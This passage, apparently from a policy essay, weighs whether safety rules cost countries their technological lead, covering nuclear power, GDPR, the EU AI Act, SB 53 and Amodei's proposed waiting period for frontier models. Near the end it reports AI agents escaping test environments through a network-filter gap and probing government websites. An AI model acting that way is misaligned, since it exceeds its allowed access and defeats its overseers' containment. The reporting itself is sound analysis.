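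Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the wider research in 2017 and found that environmental rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with other changes affecting the same industries. The rules did encourage cleaner technology, but the benefits to regulated companies did not generally cover their costs. The evidence therefore supports the modest version of Porter's hypothesis, that strict rules can stimulate some kinds of invention, but not the stronger claim that they usually pay for themselves. This comparison leaves out the gain to society from cleaner air, which is the main reason for having the rules.

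### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is probably the best case for the claim outside the famous three. American companies led the early industry, and France based most of its reactors on a design from the American company Westinghouse. American regulators tightened their requirements repeatedly during the 1970s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they demanded changes even to unfinished plants. Builders had to redo completed work while interest accumulated on loans for plants that were not yet earning money.

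American utilities cancelled dozens of reactors and ordered no new ones from 1979 until the late 2000s. China now builds more reactors than any other country, and Russia is the leading exporter.

But utilities had started cancelling orders several years before the accident. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made projects that took ten years to build very expensive. The American industry was also fragmented, with many utilities ordering different designs, while France had one state-owned utility that built the same few designs repeatedly. France and South Korea also had safety regulators, and both kept building plants.

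In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the increase in American plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Stricter rules can also create more work for supervisors, so they may account for some of the indirect expenses too.

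The United States lost its lead in building reactors, but it still has more working reactors than any other country and generates more nuclear electricity. The timing also weakens the argument that early rules caused the loss, because reactors had needed a federal licence since the 1950s, when American companies were taking the lead. The trouble came when regulators kept changing the requirements for plants already under construction. European seed companies complained of a similar problem.

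### How large are the effects?

| Rule | Estimated effect | Compared with | Did the study measure national leadership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law of 1962 | New drugs fell from about 40 to 16 a year | A forecast based on market size | No |
| The same law | Research cost of a new drug roughly doubled | Britain | No |
| US stem-cell limits of 2001 | Research 59% short in 2002–03, no clear gap by 2007 | Foreign research and RNA interference | Partly |
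| French rules for companies with 50 employees | 5.7% less innovation | Companies of other sizes, using a model | No |
| European carbon market | Up to 10% more low-carbon patents in regulated companies | Similar unregulated companies | No |

The reductions are largest where a rule blocks a particular activity or makes it much more expensive, and where scientists or companies have no other way to pay for it. Harvard could replace federal money, which poorer universities often could not do. General burdens on companies have smaller effects. Rules also change the direction of research when they leave an easier route open, as with labour-saving inventions in France and low-carbon ones under the European carbon market. The redirected research can be at least as valuable as the work it replaces, but patent counts don't measure that value.

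Only the stem-cell studies come close to measuring national leadership, and they cover scientific papers, not industries. The 1962 drug law probably deprived the world of some useful medicines, but foreign companies had to meet the same standard to sell in the United States, so the lost innovation did not imply that the United States lost its lead. Limits on research, by contrast, apply only to scientists in the country that imposes them, so laboratories elsewhere, such as in Singapore, can continue the work.

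## What effect have AI rules had on competitiveness so far?

Binding safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are so recent that any effect on national leadership would be hard to see yet. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. People who say such rules have already done harm mostly point to the years before the rules applied, to rules that do not yet apply, or to Europe's older privacy law.

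### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI models separately from their uses. Some of its rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who has put a new one on the European market since 2 August 2025 must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

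The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without the Commission's approval, whereas a seed company needs that approval before releasing a GM crop.

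For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model, order changes to it, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission describes private discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

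California's SB 53 is a milder successor to the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Start | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
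| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

California's SB 53 changes less than its critics feared. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the state required them. The law makes it riskier for them to break their own promises, but it does not forbid any kind of model or specify how much testing is enough. Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead addresses discrimination by organisations that use AI to make decisions such as hiring, and legislators postponed it before it took effect.

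China has had binding AI rules for longer than Europe. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment. These rules are largely about political control, so they provide little evidence about the cost of safety testing. But China's AI companies have been competing under regulation.

### Rules that have not started

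The AI Act's most criticised provisions concern "high-risk" uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies selling these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the software.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

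One reason for the postponement was that nobody had finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) because she thinks the EU has only gained time.

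The high-risk provisions have not yet imposed a legal duty on anyone, but they could already be discouraging investment. A company designing a medical or recruitment product today doesn't know exactly what it will have to prove in 2028, and similar uncertainty troubled European seed companies and American stem-cell scientists.

### Was Europe already behind?

*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Silicon Continent, pointed out that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. It argued that the Act "appears designed to widen" this gap. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, gives the same numbers but describes the models as "notable". The investment figures below also come from Stanford. The computing figures come from a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues,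 which covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | 2020 | $23.6 billion | $9.9 billion | Britain: $1.9 billion |
| Private investment in AI | 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | Britain: $4.5 billion |
| Notable models | 2023 | 61 | 15 | EU: 21 |
| Notable models | 2024 | 40 | 15 | EU: 3 |
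| Share of AI supercomputing power | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | Small |

The Act did not create this gap. Every figure in the table comes from before August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, and the 2020 figures are older than the first draft of the Act, which the Commission published in April 2021. Britain came third in the world for investment in 2020, so no EU country attracted even $2 billion that year. OpenAI had also released GPT-3, the model that established the American lead in large language models, before the Commission published its draft.

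The EU's AI Act could have widened the gap with the United States if investors reacted to the law before it applied. The fall from 21 European models to three in the year the Act was passed is weak evidence of that, because the numbers are small, the American count fell by a third in the same year, and the totals depend on which models the compilers considered notable. The first draft also had no chapter on general-purpose models, which limits how early anyone could have reacted. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter, said that EU governments were a week from settling their own version when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that lawmakers then added rules for these models under "enormous time pressure".

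Britain left the EU in 2020 and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet it also fell further behind the United States in private AI investment. Between 2020 and 2024, that investment grew about 2.4-fold in Britain and 4.6-fold in the United States. The comparison is rough, because Britain kept the EU's privacy law and British companies that sell AI in the EU have to obey the Act there.

There is little evidence from the period since the new duties began in August 2025. A month later, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly for a technology that the Act regulates directly. This suggests that the rules have not driven investors away from European models altogether, but it was one deal, and Mistral might have raised more without the rules. A proper test would need several years of investment figures for comparable companies inside and outside the EU.

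### The critics and a reply

Philip Meissner, who founded the European Center for Digital Competitiveness at ESCP Business School, accepts that Europe has had successes such as Mistral, but thinks they came "despite the regulation and not because of it". In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), he worries most about adoption, because only about one in five EU businesses uses AI. He believes that many companies don't know what the law allows and start their discussions of AI with lawyers instead of engineers, and that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford ten lawyers.

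The survey Meissner relies on, by the EU's statistics office, also shows that the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees using AI rose from about 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Use might have grown faster without the Act, but it more than doubled while the Act was being passed and introduced. Meissner also names energy prices as a confounder. He says that energy is the largest part of the cost of AI and that a country with twice America's energy prices will struggle to make a business case for it, whatever its safety rules.

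Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur, building software that adapts lessons to each child, who said he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. That overstates the law. The Act bans only one of the features described, inferring pupils' emotions, though it would treat his software as high-risk and make him meet the duties for such systems. But a small company may well decide that the European market isn't worth the paperwork, and European children would then go without a useful product. The duties were still a year away when he said this and have since moved to December 2027, so the example also shows that a rule can deter someone before it applies.

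In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025), Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi argue that the safety rules for the most capable models cover about ten companies worldwide, all rich enough to comply, and that other problems hold back Europe's start-ups. Founding a company takes ten minutes online in Estonia but can take months in Greece or Italy. Firms face new administrative requirements when they expand across a border, and European investors are cautious and divided among national markets. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Tamkivi is a venture capitalist who would presumably gain if European start-ups did better.

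Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different parts of the same law. Uuk and Tamkivi defend the duties for frontier models, while Meissner and Silicon Continent mostly attack the high-risk rules, which will apply to far more and far smaller companies, so both sides could be right. The defence is weakest on Mistral, a European start-up that builds large models with much less money than Google. In July 2025 its chief executive joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act, though Mistral also signed the code of practice that developers can use to show they comply.

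The Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU, but it could still hurt European developers more, because an American start-up can grow for years by selling to American customers before it has to consider EU rules.

### What compliance costs

In October 2026 a South Korean news report by Song Tae-seop put the cost of complying with the high-risk rules at about €29,300 a year for each system. The figure matches a 2021 estimate made for the Commission by consultants including the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. They calculated that compliance would cost €29,277 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost, if the company did none of what the draft law required. A company that already kept good records would pay less. The consultants also estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost a company between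 €193,000 and €330,000, a large sum for a start-up.

The Center for Data Innovation used these estimates to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The centre is part of ITIF, which receives money from technology companies. CEPS researchers replied that the centre had misused their work by applying the 17% to all AI spending, when they expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. On their figures, the extra cost would average about 1% to 3% across all systems. CEPS had an interest in defending its own study, but it was clearly right on this point.

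Both estimates are predictions from the first draft, made before the chapter on general-purpose models existed. They don't cover the cost of testing a frontier model.

The writer Scott Alexander roughly estimated the cost of AI safety laws in the United States on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in response to the objection that they would make America lose a race with China. He expected the next round of proposals to require outside safety audits and a way to verify where advanced chips are, and guessed that these would add "maybe another 1%" to costs, on top of a similarly small burden from the bills then under discussion. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 1% would be $10 million, which would pay for a lot of testing but would be trivial compared with the differences in chips and money between American and Chinese developers.

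For the later proposals, he wrote that he was going by what he had heard and did not "know the exact details". One reader objected that location checks would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another thought 1% was far too low because some safety advocates want to cap the computing power used in training, which would hold developers back more as they acquired more chips. A third replied that a cap was a different sort of rule that made little sense without an international agreement, whereas a country could adopt lighter rules alone.

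The estimate is plausible for audits and published reports, but much less plausible for changes to hardware. It also counts only money, and in a fast-moving field a developer may care more about time. A test that costs almost nothing but delays a release by two months could matter more than an expensive one that runs alongside training. The cost of an audit is largely fixed, so 1% of the biggest developer's budget could be 10% for a developer with a tenth of that budget, unless the law exempts smaller companies, as SB 53 largely does.

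### Products that reached Europe late

The most visible effect of European regulation on AI so far is that some products arrived late.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy law |
| Llama 3.2, Meta's models that can read images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded EU users | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
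| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | Competition law |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not specified |

The companies chose these delays, and they had an incentive to blame the law. Apple and Meta were in disputes with the Commission at the time, and withholding a popular product from European customers puts pressure on politicians. But regulators did intervene in some cases. Ireland's data protection authority had raised concerns about Bard and asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts.

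The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so they cannot be blamed for any of these delays. Sora also reached Britain late, although neither the AI Act nor the EU's newer competition law applies there. The delays lasted from under three months to a year and a half and mainly affected adoption. The Llama licence may have done more damage, because European start-ups lost a free model they could have built on. European developers could also have gained from a few months without American competition, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

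### What the privacy law did to investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. It has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects. Their studies are the best evidence available on how a broad European technology law affects young companies.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States just before and after the law took effect. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%, both relative to the American trend. They assumed that European and American investment would otherwise have moved together, so an American boom in those months would exaggerate the effect. The study also covered only a short period, when some investors may have been waiting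 to see how regulators would behave.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that after the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The loss of new apps is more worrying, because some of them might have become popular. But the GDPR covers any app offered to Europeans, wherever its developer lives, so the study shows a loss of innovation but not that Europe lost ground to America.

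The third study addresses that question more directly. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison predicted. The researchers used an economic model to calculate that the law had made data about 20% more expensive for these companies. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who reported on European competitiveness for the Commission in 2024, cites this figure in his criticism of the GDPR. But the law was partly meant to reduce data storage, so not all of the 26% drop is a loss, and the researchers did not weigh the benefits of better privacy against the cost.

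Together, these studies make it likely that the GDPR reduced investment in young European technology companies, at least for a time. It probably also made AI that depends on personal data harder to develop in Europe. The GDPR took effect three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it is more likely than the Act to have contributed to the gap. But it can explain only a small part of the gap, because American investment in AI was already far ahead, and in 2024 it was 24 times Britain's.

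The GDPR applies to almost every company with customers, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will also reach many small firms, so these studies are relevant to those rules. The studies are little help in predicting the effects of the Act's duties for frontier models, which affect only a few large developers.

### Could a British law cut off access to foreign models?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, gave a different reason for not passing an AI law. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He also said that managing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI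 risks go away*).

Reynolds's argument is about adopting AI. Britain has no lead to lose in making the most advanced models, which come from the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) explains that British organisations mostly rent AI through subscriptions and cloud services, and that a duty on foreign suppliers could affect many industries at once. Reynolds also fears that Britain would lack the technology it needs to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks. That loss could be serious, and it could happen much faster than an industry declines, because a supplier can withdraw a model in a day.

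The delayed launches in the EU show that this can happen, but most of the products arrived eventually, which suggests that it would usually be temporary. The leading developers still sell in the EU under a law that lets the Commission inspect their models, and the Commission reports that most of the developers concerned have signed the code of practice. Britain has less bargaining power because its economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. A developer that would accept a test to keep its European customers might not do so for British ones alone. Much would depend on the details of the law. Developers would have little reason to leave if Britain accepted the tests they already carry out for the EU.

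Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials also worry that a new regulator might lead American companies to stop voluntarily letting the government's AI Security Institute test their models before release. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament published in November, says that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access" and recommends filling the gap with legal powers. The committee also argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so safety rules could increase its use.

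Neither side has much evidence. The committee's claim about trust is reasonable, but AI use in Europe has risen quickly ahead of the safety rules taking effect. Reynolds did not name any developer that had threatened to leave Britain.

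## How far do the three cases carry over to frontier AI?

The AI laws now in force mostly require the developers of the largest models to test them, report serious incidents and publish what they do about safety. None of these laws contains a restriction comparable to the speed limit of four miles an hour. But some people who build frontier AI now want stricter rules. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, states in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

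On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for an American law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). One of its five principles is what he calls a speed limit. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the details. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

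| | Locomotive Acts | EU crop rules | US recombinant DNA guidelines | AI laws in force | Amodei's proposed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they restrict | Use on roads | Growing and sale | Publicly funded research | Sale, through duties on developers | Use of a new model in AI research |
| Severity | Near-ban on fast vehicles | No new approvals | Containment, with some experiments almost impossible | Testing, reporting and publishing | 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model |
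| Duration | 31 years, 11 of them with petrol cars | About 6 years, then stricter laws | 30 months before the first relaxation | Since August 2025 in the EU and January 2026 in California | Not yet law |
| Same limit for rivals? | No | Yes in Europe, no at home | Mostly yes | Yes, if they sell in the EU | Not abroad, unless governments agree |
| Could work move abroad? | Yes, and French and German firms were already there | Large companies moved research | Rarely | Yes, but EU duties still apply to sales there | Hard to move, but foreign laboratories could carry on |
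| Pace of the field | Race speeds more than doubled in five years | 8 to 12 years for a new crop | Months mattered in the insulin race | Months between models | Months between models |
| First revision | 13 years for the flag, 31 for the speed limit | About 12 years | 30 months | High-risk rules postponed before they began | An agency could lengthen the wait |

The two AI columns differ from each other as much as they differ from the historical ones, so a case that is weak evidence about a duty to publish a report may be better evidence about a compulsory wait.

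Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), and found no perfect match. The best comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous models need scarce equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If almost anyone can build dangerous models on ordinary computers, those controls would not work, and the history of genetic engineering is more relevant.

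Vermeer found two important differences between AI and recombinant DNA. Biologists worked with cell cultures and other physical things that inspectors could find, while an AI model is a set of files that anyone can copy. The biologists were also a fairly small group who broadly agreed that the risks were worth taking seriously. Vermeer saw no such agreement about AI, and pointed out that many people who signed a 2023 call for an AI pause had ignored it.

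The second difference has since narrowed. By September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The comparison fitted badly in 2024 and may fit better now, but that could change again.

### Closing a market and requiring a test

The Locomotive Acts and the crop moratorium did most of their harm by closing a market, whereas developers who obey today's AI laws can still release their models. These two cases therefore give little reason to think that requiring developers to test and report would drive the industry away. The recombinant DNA guidelines are a closer match because they let most work continue under certain conditions, and the United States kept its lead while they were in force.

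But a testing requirement can turn into a ban if officials never decide what counts as a pass, much as Europe's crop approvals stopped when governments became unwilling to grant them. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block companies from training a model as well as from releasing it. He would require a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks officials can't avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risk is still so weak.

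*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal to approve AI models much as regulators approve aircraft, explains part of the difficulty. The rules for large airliners contain thousands of specific conditions, drawn from decades of flying and accidents. Frontier AI has only a few years of experience to draw on, and its models outgrow nearly every standard test within a few years. An approval law could therefore stall even if nobody wanted it to. The crop moratorium is a fair warning about approval laws, but not about the AI laws now in force.

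### Who else has to obey

Rules on sales apply to foreign and domestic sellers alike. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer in San Francisco has the same duties to European customers as one in Paris, so the Paris developer could not escape them by moving its laboratory abroad. The Locomotive Acts also applied equally to British and imported cars, but they hurt British makers more because those makers would have sold mainly at home and learned from local customers. AI developers depend less on their home market because they can sell abroad over the internet from the start. Strict rules at home therefore hurt them less than they hurt a car maker in 1895, although a start-up without the money or contacts to sell abroad may fare little better.

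A rule on research applies only to laboratories that a government can reach. Amodei's wait is such a rule, so a Chinese developer could ignore it, just as laboratories in Singapore could ignore American limits on stem-cell funding.

American encryption controls are a useful precedent that the popular argument usually omits. Vermeer recounts that for about two decades the US government classed encryption products as munitions. American companies could not export the stronger ones unless the authorities could obtain a spare key. Foreign competitors had no such restriction, and there is some evidence that the American software industry suffered significant losses as a result. Determined foreign buyers still obtained strong encryption. A National Academies report criticized the controls in 1996, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years. American companies lost sales but continued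 to lead the world in software, so the case shows that a rule binding only one country's firms can hurt their business even if the country keeps its lead.

Encryption software can run on almost any computer, but training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and American companies could not quickly move that much equipment abroad. The more realistic danger is that Chinese developers, who already have their own laboratories and chips, would keep working while the Americans waited.

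### Short leads

The best reason to think that AI rules could do more harm than the historical ones is the speed of the field. *Certified Safe* warns that "no lead is ever longer than a year" in frontier AI, so the tolerable delay "may be quite small", even though it argues for regulation. American biologists may have lost a year or two in the most restricted areas and still stayed ahead, but a one-year delay in AI could erase a country's entire lead.

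The proposal does give reasons to expect shorter delays. Regulators would have only a few models to assess at a time, and most tests on a model take far less time than a clinical trial. Regulators would also get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved many more of them. But that took 42 years, and an AI regulator would need to learn much faster. Oversight can also protect a lead. *Certified Safe* would require developers to guard against model theft, which lets a rival catch up immediately.

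Abiri agrees that leads are short but draws the opposite conclusion. If an advantage disappears within months because the technology spreads so easily, a country that drops its safety rules to move faster gives up lasting protection for a temporary gain. By the same reasoning, a country that a safety rule delays by a few months can soon catch up.

Both arguments are sound as far as they go. The disagreement is about whether an early lead has permanent effects. It did not with cars, because British makers could start late and still overtake the French, but it might with AI if AI speeds up AI research. The first country with a model that can do much of a researcher's work could use it to build a better model sooner, and use that one to build the next. A lead of a few months might then grow into a gap that rivals could not close.

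Abiri's argument about temporary leads is much weaker in that situation. But Abiri also argues that countries racing to build such systems would end up deploying ones they could not control, which would make winning the race worth little.

Nobody knows how strongly these gains will compound. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from different guesses about how quickly AI will transform the physical world once it can match human experts. Forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. In a model described in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027 if it quickly learns which research results have real value, and in February 2029 if it learns this slowly.

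### An illustration: a six-month lead

The effect of Amodei's proposal on national leadership depends on details that are easier to see in a numerical example. The one below is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers, and both would otherwise advance at the same speed. Suppose also that an American law makes developers wait before using each much stronger model to help build the next, and that all their progress stops during the wait while Chinese developers continue. Each 60-day wait would then shorten the lead by two months, so three 60-day waits or two 90-day waits would eliminate it.

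More generally, the remaining lead is the original lead minus the number of waits × the length of each wait × the share of normal progress lost while waiting.

| Assumption | Lead after one wait | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, all work stops, rivals do not wait | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 90 days, all work stops, rivals do not wait | 3 months | None | 3 months behind |
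| 60 days, work continues at half speed, rivals do not wait | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 90 days, work continues at half speed, rivals do not wait | 4.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Rivals wait too | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

If the wait happens only once, the lead shrinks to three or four months and stays there. If the Chinese also have to wait when they reach the same stage, the lead narrows during the American wait and recovers during theirs.

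Amodei's proposal would let researchers keep working with the previous model, and the wait as he describes it would not prevent the company from selling the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that if a company waited 60 days with each new model, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive about four months later than otherwise. The delay is small because the previous model is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

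Subtracting Gould and Bostock's 126 days from a six-month lead would leave a little under two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

The example leaves out two things. Rivals can copy published methods, which would shorten the lead even without a wait. And if progress speeds up, each day of the lead represents a larger difference in ability. A 60-day wait would still set the leader back by no more than 60 days, but those days could matter much more in 2028 than in 2024. The danger is greatest if a rival overtakes the leader during a wait and then has the better research tools.

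Critics who worry more about safety than about China object that Amodei's proposed wait is too short. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote him as hoping to gain "an extra year or two" and point out that the wait would gain much less. A wait short enough to preserve a six-month lead cannot provide a year of extra safety research.

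Some safety measures need not delay research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. New capabilities arrive later if the developer takes extra power for safety from capability research, but on the same dates as before if it takes the power from customers. In the main version of the model, taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 25% to 14%. Customers who get less computing power may switch to a competitor, but a country could lose some sales that way and still keep its lead in invention.

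### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, although no law required it to. On 20 September, an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to this incident. According to Condon, OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The company promised to resume only when confident it had more safeguards.

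The company remained a leading developer after the pause, but this is weak evidence that pauses are harmless. Even a two-week halt would use up only about 8% of a six-month lead, and ordinary technical problems can delay a model for longer. The pause also covered only internal development. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), so customers had little reason to leave.

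Too much else was happening at OpenAI to isolate the effect. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company had already paused some frontier training in August. In late September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems put it (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

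OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, was slowing down too. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own models broke out of test environments. If both companies lost time, comparing them cannot show how far the pause set OpenAI back.

A company can also choose to pause when pausing would hurt it least, whereas a law applies even at bad times. Still, the episode shows that a leading developer was willing to stop for a time without an agreement with its rivals, and OpenAI expects to do so again.

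Anthropic has since made its own voluntary commitments. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but this longer delay may matter less. Lifland estimates that it will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, while 14-day waits with every new model would add up to between two and four weeks. The length of a halt is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about national leadership.

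### Waiting alone or together

Amodei opposes a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he answers the objection about China by arguing that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on exports of advanced chips.

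Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei and Lifland agree that a country acting alone can safely wait only as long as its lead allows, but they disagree about how much time safety requires.

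The three historical cases support that distinction. France had no equivalent of the Locomotive Acts and took the lead over Britain. America's rivals in recombinant DNA adopted similar rules and relaxed them at about the same time, and America stayed ahead. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the United States had other advantages. Still, a delay that everyone shares does not change the order, as the last row of the illustration shows.

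Biologists found it easier to agree than governments would today, because their agreement involved fewer people and much less money. Vermeer reports that even a delegation of five Soviet scientists joined the consensus at Asilomar. But agreement on a rule does not ensure that everyone follows it. The Chinese scientist who claimed in 2018 to have created the first gene-edited babies broke his country's rules, and other researchers who knew about the work did not stop him.

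Developers would also need a way to check on one another. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for them to negotiate a joint framework that outsiders could verify. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to verify waiting periods. A developer would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. This could work between companies that admit auditors, but an American government could rely on it only if China admitted them too.

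Governments have made a little progress on cooperation. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Sharing information is useful, but it would not make a Chinese laboratory delay its work.

### Which lessons carry over

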